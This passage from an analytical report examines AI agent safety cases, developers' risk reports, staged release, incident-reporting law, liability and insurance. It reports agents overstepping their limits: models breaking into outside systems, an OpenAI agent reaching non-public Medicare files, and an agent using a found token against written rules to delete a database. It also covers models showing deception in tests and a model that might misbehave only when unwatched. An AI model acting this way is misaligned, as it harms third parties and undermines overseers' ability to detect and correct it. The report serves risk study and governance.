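The top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, which is equivalent to less than one such harm every 2,500 years. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team listed as a defeater that it had not derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything. It allotted half of the permitted risk to harm involving human malice, a quarter to mistakes, and a quarter to scheming, in which an agent secretly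 pursues aims of its own. Mistakes therefore had a limit of 1 in 40,000, but the team left the argument for this limit to a separate safety case, which it did not write. The trial therefore shows little about how to prove that accidents are rare, but more about what a customer needs from a model's developer.

The team first tried to use Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming as a component case. This failed for three reasons:

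- The case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model.
- It concerned "severe harm", which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.
- Its authors and outside reviewers had found defeaters that nobody had resolved.

RobotCorp's team then found that it could not justify deploying the agent as planned. It restricted the agent to product development and added safeguards, including physical limits on the robots that would apply regardless of what the software did. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the safeguards. By the end of the trial, the team had not gathered evidence that the new safeguards worked, and 17 of the 18 defeaters in its table were still open or unresolved.

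Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply three things with a model: the conditions under which their safety claims hold, an analysis of how the model can fail and how often, and test results for an identified configuration. For the office agent, a component case might include a claim like this:

> This version of the model makes a harmful error in fewer than one in 500 tasks that contain any of the 200 listed hazards, provided that the harness identifies pointers and never drops the user's instructions from a long session.

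The company could then check that its harness meets the conditions, without repeating every trial, and it would know that the claim lapses when the model changes. It would still have to search for hazards that aren't on the developer's list.

For scheming, Barrett and colleagues expect that developers will no longer be able to argue that their most capable models lack the ability to do harm, and they know of no component case that argues from a model's good intentions instead. A component case about accidents would need measured error rates on known hazards rather than proof that a model has no hidden aims, and developers could begin measuring those rates now.

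## How well do developers' published safety arguments hold up?

No major developer seems to have published a full argument that everyday accidents will be rare when millions of people use its agents. The nearest thing to a public safety case is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues that the company's models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Outside reviewers agreed that the risk was low but thought the evidence did not establish it. The report also leaves out most of the accidents that agents have caused so far.

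### What Anthropic argues

The report covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the closest to accident risk, because the harm comes from the model rather than from a user or an attacker. Anthropic considers how a model with powerful access inside an organisation might use it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. It lists eight pathways, including one where a model does deliberately poor safety research and one where it starts running outside its developer's control. Six begin inside Anthropic, and the other two concern rival AI developers and major governments.

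Anthropic calls a process inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's principles for the model. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary, that this definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic adds up three kinds:

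expected catastrophic harm = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each kind of risk is the product of three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In its claims, Anthropic rates each factor.

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share that safeguards miss |
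|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (claim 4) | See left | Low (claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers, and claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

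Most of this depends on claim 1, that the models lack strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence). Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. The earlier calculation of overall confidence for the office agent relied on doubts about its sub-claims being independent. That assumption doesn't hold here, because a mistake about claim 1 could undermine several other claims at once.

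Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in claim 1 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The chance that Anthropic has overlooked a dangerous form of misalignment is 1% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that claim 1 is false. Better evidence for claim 1 would therefore help more than better evidence for most of the other claims.

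Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anybody can measure its terms. The safety claims mostly use words such as "unlikely" and "low", so it is hard to say what observation would prove one of them wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that companies across the industry don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

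### Why the rating rose

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview kept that rating but put the risk higher than for earlier models. The August report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

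Anthropic thought its claims still supported a rating of "very low" for the eight pathways, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This seems right, since a company that has just learned it missed a serious problem should trust its other conclusions less. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that the overall rating could not have been "very low" anyway. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source.

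### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Several of Anthropic's claims rest largely on it not having observed problems. It treats known misalignment as limited partly because it has seen no sign of models hiding worse behaviour. It thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, partly because earlier models trained in similar ways showed none and its tests of the current models found none. It argues the same way about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence.

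How much a clean search proves depends on how likely the search was to find the problem. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the problem exists, and d the chance that the search would detect it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the problem exists becomes

p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Chance that the search would detect the problem | Chance that the problem exists after a clean search |
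|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Repeating the search helps only if the later tests could find what the first one missed.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of d, and it is not very reassuring. The company overlooked a gap in its screening for chemical and biological dangers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The lack of alarms during those months was not evidence of safety for the part of the screening with the gap.

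The break-ins during security tests are another example. Anthropic's first search, in July, found three of the four. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and Anthropic found only in August, while gathering material to share with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice misalignment, given that it overlooked the first three incidents until it went back to look.

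In Anthropic's later, wider search, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate, d, is above 47%. This bound also assumes that unknown incidents resemble the known ones, which all came from tests built by the same outside partner.

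Anthropic also has more direct evidence. It deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found that their misbehaviour was easy to notice. These experiments measure d, at least for the kinds of misalignment that researchers think to create. Misalignment that arises by itself may be subtler, and Anthropic concludes from the experiments only that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It became less confident in this part of the argument after the Hugging Face incident.

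A clean test record is better evidence against pervasive misalignment than against context-dependent misalignment, because tests should usually reveal a problem that occurs almost everywhere. If a model behaves badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, as Mowshowitz fears, the chance of detecting the problem is close to zero however many tests the developer runs.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards relies less on not having observed problems. For most threats from its own use of the models, it argues that a model would need several attempts to do catastrophic harm, some of them where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and could then intervene. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt and a model needs ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But this assumes that the chance of catching each attempt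 is independent of the others. If the same gap in monitoring hides all ten, needing more attempts doesn't make the model more likely to be caught.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic published the first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. It concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version because they were commercially sensitive or could have helped people misuse its models, but it showed both reviewers the full text (Anthropic, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

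Since then, Anthropic has moved from reporting on single models to reporting on all its models every three to six months, starting with its *Risk Report* (February 2026). METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than judging one model when it is released. A model can do harm inside the company before it is released, or even if it is never released.

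In its reviews of the 2026 reports, METR generally accepts Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. In the February report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was small and provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because more evidence, including METR's own tests, had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

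Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the August report in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

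The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions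 and describe in general terms what was missing.

A safety case has to argue convincingly for its claim, so a reviewer can agree that a risk is low without accepting the safety case. By that standard, the February section on automated research and the August section on misalignment both fell short, even though METR thought their conclusions were probably right. METR had no power to delay anything in either case.

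A safety argument based on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic is finding capabilities harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that, in the section on automated research, Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Without reliable measurements of capability, a developer will struggle to show that its models can't cause harm.

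### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it tests models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a set level of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. These documents report which tests the developer ran and whether a model crossed a threshold, but unlike Anthropic's report, they don't normally set out a full argument from the results to a claim about total risk. The results can still affect decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests.

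Google DeepMind has published one argument in the form of a safety case. The argument is that a model would need to act stealthily and understand its own situation to do severe harm by scheming, and that tests show the model can't do this well enough. Barrett and colleagues could not use this case for their hypothetical robot company, partly because its authors and outside reviewers had found defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) that remained unresolved.

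METR has also assessed companies that don't publish reports like Anthropic's. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the evaluation results could be misleading. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the evaluation, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such answers provide evidence beyond test scores, but they rely on the developer being truthful.

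METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR says its greater access let it put a limit on how large the risk could be without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Like Anthropic's report, the assessment covers agents that act against their developer's wishes inside the company, and it was not designed to estimate how often customers lose files.

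### Applying these arguments to everyday accidents

Anthropic's definitions exclude most everyday accidents, either because honest mistakes don't count as misalignment or because claim 2 covers only harm that contributes to a catastrophe. Claude's deletion of William Baude's lecture notes was probably an honest mistake. The PocketOS deletion could count as known misalignment, because the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file and broke written rules, which a reasonable person might call clearly objectionable. But losing a car-rental database doesn't contribute to a catastrophe, so claim 2 doesn't cover it. In the running example, the office agent could cause 9,000 serious losses a quarter instead of the permitted 90 without making any of Anthropic's eight claims false.

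The argument from limited capabilities, which METR found the most convincing, doesn't help with accidents, because any agent that can edit files can also ruin them. The argument from repeated attempts doesn't help much either, since the PocketOS agent needed only one attempt to cause damage.

The eight pathways only partly cover common-cause failures. Pervasive misalignment would be a common cause, since every copy of a model would share it. But none of the pathways involves a faulty update, a cloud outage, or a change to a popular operating system that misleads millions of agents in the same week.

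The pathways also barely cover third parties. The only outside organisations they include are other AI developers and major governments, so the argument leaves out people like those who came to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers. The break-ins affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test, and Anthropic notified them. The report treats these incidents mainly as a reason to be less certain about catastrophic risk, not as harm to be limited for its own sake.

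Anthropic's argument about catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models is about one page long. It considers such harm less likely than harm from internal use, because it thinks outside use is smaller in volume and more cautious. Everyday accidents are probably more likely in customers' use, since many customers lack the backups and technical knowledge that Anthropic's engineers have. Anthropic also thinks its safeguards are "likely" to prevent most catastrophic harm from internal use but only "somewhat likely" to do so for customers' use.

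The report's timing also limits its use for judging a release. It describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and mainly analyses two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic released Opus 5 after that date, so anyone deciding whether to give it access to their files would have found no argument about it in the latest report.

Mowshowitz doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out other dangers. A developer prepares for the dangers on its own list, so good protection against them is little evidence of protection against unexpected ones. His example is the Hugging Face incident, in which much of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals. A list of hazards for the office agent would have the same weakness.

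Developers publish some evidence about everyday accidents, mostly in system cards. Anthropic reports in its cards how often models take destructive actions in simulations, and OpenAI has tested whether its coding agent avoids destroying users' data. But these results mainly bear on one of the seven sub-claims in the office agent's case, the one about errors.

Developers could cover more of the sub-claims by adapting Anthropic's formula, because its three factors are easier to measure for accidental deletions than for misalignment. A developer could also test its monitoring software by staging deletions in test accounts and counting how many the software reports.

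### Why developers concentrate on catastrophes

Part of the reason is the documents' purpose. Anthropic wrote the 2025 pilot as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The February 2026 report kept this focus and is separate from the system cards. In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR noted that the report did not aim to cover other negative impacts of AI. It would therefore be unfair to treat these documents as failed attempts to show that everyday accidents are rare.

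The emphasis on internal use also makes sense for catastrophic risk, because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily in August, including to write software and produce training data. A model that damaged this work could affect every later model, and so every customer.

OpenAI's reasons are more explicit. Under its 2025 framework, it tracks a type of risk only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rules like these keep a safety team focused on disasters that nobody could learn from by trial and error. When losses are small, a developer can count them and correct its product.

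That is a good reason to deal with catastrophes first, but the argument works for small losses only if developers do count them. A threshold for single disasters also misses harm that accumulates. Ten million serious losses of $10,000 each add up to $100 billion. If agents caused 1,000 such losses a day, no single day would look like a catastrophe, but the total would reach $100 billion in about 27 years.

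## What has to happen after release, and who decides?

A developer can learn from small accidents only if it hears about them soon enough to limit the damage. In a staged release, the developer usually decides alone when to widen access. Incident-reporting laws for AI developers mainly cover disasters.

### How a staged release works

Before a staged release, the developer decides what share of users will get the new version at each stage, how long each stage will last, what to measure, and which results will stop the release. Stopping can mean a halt, in which nobody else gets the new version, or a rollback, in which everyone returns to the old one.

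Suppose the company behind the office agent sends out an update that harms 5% of tasks, and takes six hours to notice the fault and roll back. At full release, agents carry out 2.5 million tasks in six hours, so the fault harms 125,000 of them. If only 1% of users have the update, it harms 1,250. The company might use a plan like this one, again with invented numbers:

| Share of users | Length of stage | Tasks in the stage | Tasks the fault harms in six hours | Failure rate that a clean stage rules out |
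|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 day | 10,000 | 125 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1% | 3 days | 300,000 | 1,250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 7 days | 7 million | 12,500 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 100% | No limit | 10 million a day | 125,000 | Depends on time |

The last column uses the rule of three. After 11 days without a serious loss, the company still can't rule out a failure rate four times the permitted rate of one in ten million. Releasing in stages protects most users from common faults, but rare faults will usually reach everyone.

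Serious losses are also too rare to serve as the alarm. At the permitted rate, the 1% group would suffer one about every 100 days. The company needs a more frequent sign of trouble, such as users restoring files from backups. Suppose users normally do this after one task in 1,000. The 1% group carries out 25,000 tasks in six hours, so the company should expect about 25 restorations and could halt the release at 36. If an update doubled the restoration rate, the count would reach 36 about 98% of the time. With a harmless update, the count would reach 36 about 2% of the time, so a company that checks four times a day would get a false alarm roughly every 11 days.

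The update that harms 5% of tasks would set off this alarm in about ten minutes if everyone affected restored a file immediately. Most of the six hours is therefore the time people take to notice the damage.

A random sample of users is better than volunteers, because people who volunteer for early versions are often programmers with good backups. The company should also compare the sample with similar users of the old version, since restorations might rise for other reasons, such as a tax deadline.

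A rollback restores the old software but not the files that agents have already deleted. The company therefore needs a record of what each agent did under the update, so it can tell affected users what to check. It also needs a safe way to handle half-finished jobs.

Staging an update that repairs a fault lets the fault cause harm for longer. If the fault causes ten serious losses a day, about 100 more will happen under the 11-day plan before everyone has the repair. A company would reasonably use a faster schedule in that case.

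### The Medicare incident

Staged release does not address accidents during a developer's own training and testing. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

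The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or login details, or deleted any data. The direct damage was apparently small. But Services Australia was a third party that had not agreed to any test, and it didn't know about the access for 84 days.

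OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message the following afternoon. Detection therefore took up to 54 of the 84 days, and another 29 passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Faster detection would have saved more time but is technically hard, whereas OpenAI could have sent the email weeks earlier. The agency confirmed on 15 September that its site had a security weakness, which other people could presumably have exploited in the meantime.

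The government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for incidents like this one. It also calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

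OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response, and calls the event a new kind of cyber incident. The company promised an Australian task force. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have alerted the government sooner, and that he outlined changes including immediate incident reporting.

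On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, but that reporting would cover misaligned behaviour as well as security breaches. The wider scope matters for accidents because an agent can wipe a customer's database without a security breach.

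### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, the day it apologised to Australia, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported that tests had found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

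The decision shows that a developer's safety tests can stop a commercially important release. It is weaker evidence of how good the tests are. Outsiders don't know exactly what standard OpenAI set or how far the model fell short, and a competitor could set a lower standard. A model that fails its tests is also an easier case than a dangerous model that passes. The tests matter more in the second case, which nobody announces.

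### What the law requires developers to report

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply. For each new model, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its systemic risk acceptable. This report is the closest thing in these laws to a compulsory safety case, but it focuses on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four.

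California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three sets of rules include deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
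| | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
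| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. At the permitted rate of one $10,000 loss a day, the office agent would take about 270 years to do $1 billion of damage, and no single incident would come close. Even a billion-dollar accident might not count, because the law also requires the incident to involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack or a model evading control. An agent that wipes databases by mistake may have done none of these.

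The loss of Baude's lecture notes and the PocketOS deletion would clearly fall below California's threshold. So would the deletion of users' files and entire business databases by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in OECD's AI-generated entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The EU's threshold is less clear, because it sets no fixed value for "serious harm to property". The permanent loss of a company's only database might qualify, but the loss of notes that a professor recovered from Dropbox would not.

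The Medicare incident also fits these categories badly, since nobody was hurt and the breached system wasn't OpenAI's. OpenAI had the same problem when its agents filled a German wiki. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fitted neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI's managers had known about the incident for weeks before Reuters revealed it.

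Older laws cover some accidents that the AI laws miss. Under the EU's data protection rules, the accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach, and the organisation responsible for the data must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours. If an agent lost a European car-rental firm's customer bookings, the firm might therefore have to report the loss. But the duty falls on the firm, not the agent's developer, so the regulator may never learn that the same agent has caused similar losses elsewhere.

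Official guidance addresses everyday accidents more directly, but it is voluntary. The Singapore government's January 2026 governance framework for agents advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to make people accountable for them. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) covers testing, monitoring and human control, though it is about AI in general.

Lowering the legal thresholds would produce better records than the public incident collections, but regulators could not read a report on every mistake. If users restore a file after one task in 1,000, the office agent alone would generate 10,000 reports a day. The safety case allows 90 serious losses a quarter, so a workable rule might require a separate report for each serious loss, but only totals for smaller losses and for tasks.

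### What liability adds

If a company has to pay for the harm its agent does, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm. If courts made the office agent's developer pay for every serious loss, a total of $3.65 million a year, the developer would adopt any safeguard that cost less than the losses it prevented. But it still wouldn't introduce the 48-hour delay on permanent deletions, which costs $4 million a year and prevents $2.9 million of losses, although the ALARP principle would require the delay. If only half the victims claimed, the delay would save the company $1.5 million a year.

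Many victims won't claim compensation. Third parties may not know that an agent was involved, users may have accepted terms that limit what they can claim, and few people will go to court over $1,000. Victims may also struggle to show whether the developer, the deployer or the user was at fault.

New EU rules remove part of this difficulty for products released after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover destroyed data only if its owner is an individual who didn't use it professionally. Family photographs would qualify, but Baude's lecture notes and PocketOS's database would not, even if the deletions had happened in Europe.

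Criminal law fits accidents poorly because it usually depends on what somebody intended or knew. After the Medicare incident, the Australian government wanted to pursue charges if possible but had not worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). It has since agreed to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the crime. Under a similar law for agents, a developer could use its safety case as evidence of adequate procedures. That would give the developer a strong reason to write one, but it might also give it a reason to leave out anything a prosecutor could use.

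### Why insurers worry about simultaneous claims

Insurance pays victims even when the company responsible cannot, and an insurer can charge more to customers who take fewer precautions. For example, an insurer might have charged a firm like PocketOS less if it had kept its backups in a separate place, so the firm might have learned of the problem before the accident.

Insurers currently don't price most of this risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that most of insurers' exposure is "silent coverage", where existing cyber and liability policies may cover an agent's accidents without mentioning agents. Some insurers have started to exclude AI, which leaves their customers without cover for these accidents. Trout has a commercial interest because he works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, but his co-authors include researchers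 from universities and AI developers as well as other insurers.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues think this will work badly for agents because the technology changes faster than claims accumulate. They suggest setting prices from performance tests and the customer's safeguards instead. But the price will be wrong if test results don't predict accidents in ordinary use.

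The larger worry is a common-cause failure. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. An insurer covering the office agent's million users would need about $3.65 in premiums per user per year to pay for one $10,000 loss a day. If the faulty update reached everyone, and one in ten of the 125,000 harmed tasks cost its user $1,000, the insurer would owe $12.5 million for a single afternoon, more than three years of those premiums. If the update reached only 1% of users, it would owe $125,000. An insurer therefore has good reason to ask how a developer releases its updates, although its customer may be a small firm that has no say in how they are released.

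Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers until they can insure them. This protects the insurers but leaves customers without cover for the accidents most likely to affect everyone at once. For the largest losses, the paper proposes other arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, a mutual fund owned by AI developers, and government support. It also calls for compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots to report near misses.

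### Should agents need approval before release?

Liability and insurance mostly deal with harm after it has happened. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that an agent is safe enough before releasing it, as regulators do for medicines and airliners. The strongest reason to require this is that third parties bear some of the risk but have no say in the decision to release. Competition also gives each developer a reason to release early, and outside reviewers such as METR can't make a developer delay a release.

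But a developer can hardly collect 30 million representative tasks without releasing the agent to some users. A regulator that required that many before release would in effect ban the agent, and one that accepted far fewer might give the public false confidence.

Delay can also be expensive. The office agent saves its users $20 million worth of time a day. If an update makes it 10% more useful, a 90-day review costs users $180 million. To justify that cost, the review would have to prevent 18,000 serious losses, or have an 18% chance of preventing a billion-dollar accident. A one-week review costs $14 million and would need only a 1.4% chance of preventing such an accident. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for a major change, such as letting agents make payments without a spending limit, than for each routine update.

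Approval before release would also not have prevented the Medicare incident, because OpenAI was using the agent internally. A rule that covered internal use would have to apply as soon as an agent in training could reach other people's systems.

Regulators could approve wider access in steps. California does this for driverless cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. The state can also withdraw them. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. For agents, a permit could limit the share of users with access, or what the agent is permitted to do, until the developer had shown its accident counts from the previous step. The regulator would need its own way to check those counts, since a developer that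 wanted to expand would benefit from undercounting accidents.

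## How should research priorities change?

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five accident problems in 2016, researchers mostly had to imagine the accidents. Now they can study real ones. Wide use also changes which questions matter most. For example, even very rare failures become important.

### From average scores to rare failures

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes. An agent that completes 90% gets the same score whether its failures are badly formatted reports or deleted databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use twelve measures instead, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The measures cover four qualities:

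- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. Accuracy rose faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks. Agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in the next. Most coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded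 the request.

The results most relevant to accidents were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the customer-service tasks, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, serious failures, so the small rise in that score doesn't mean that agents are nearly as accident-prone as they were two years ago.

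The way they measure consistency may also explain part of the gap. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent's score therefore falls at first when it starts to solve a task it used to fail every time.

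Reliability should be studied separately from capability. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but one that succeeds 99% of the time can still do serious harm in the remaining 1%, and its average score would not show this. Running each of 165 tasks five times doesn't solve the problem, because by the rule of three, even 825 runs without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 275. Finding rarer failures requires trials built around known hazards, or forecasts like those Jones and colleagues make from near misses.

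### From attacks to ordinary hazards

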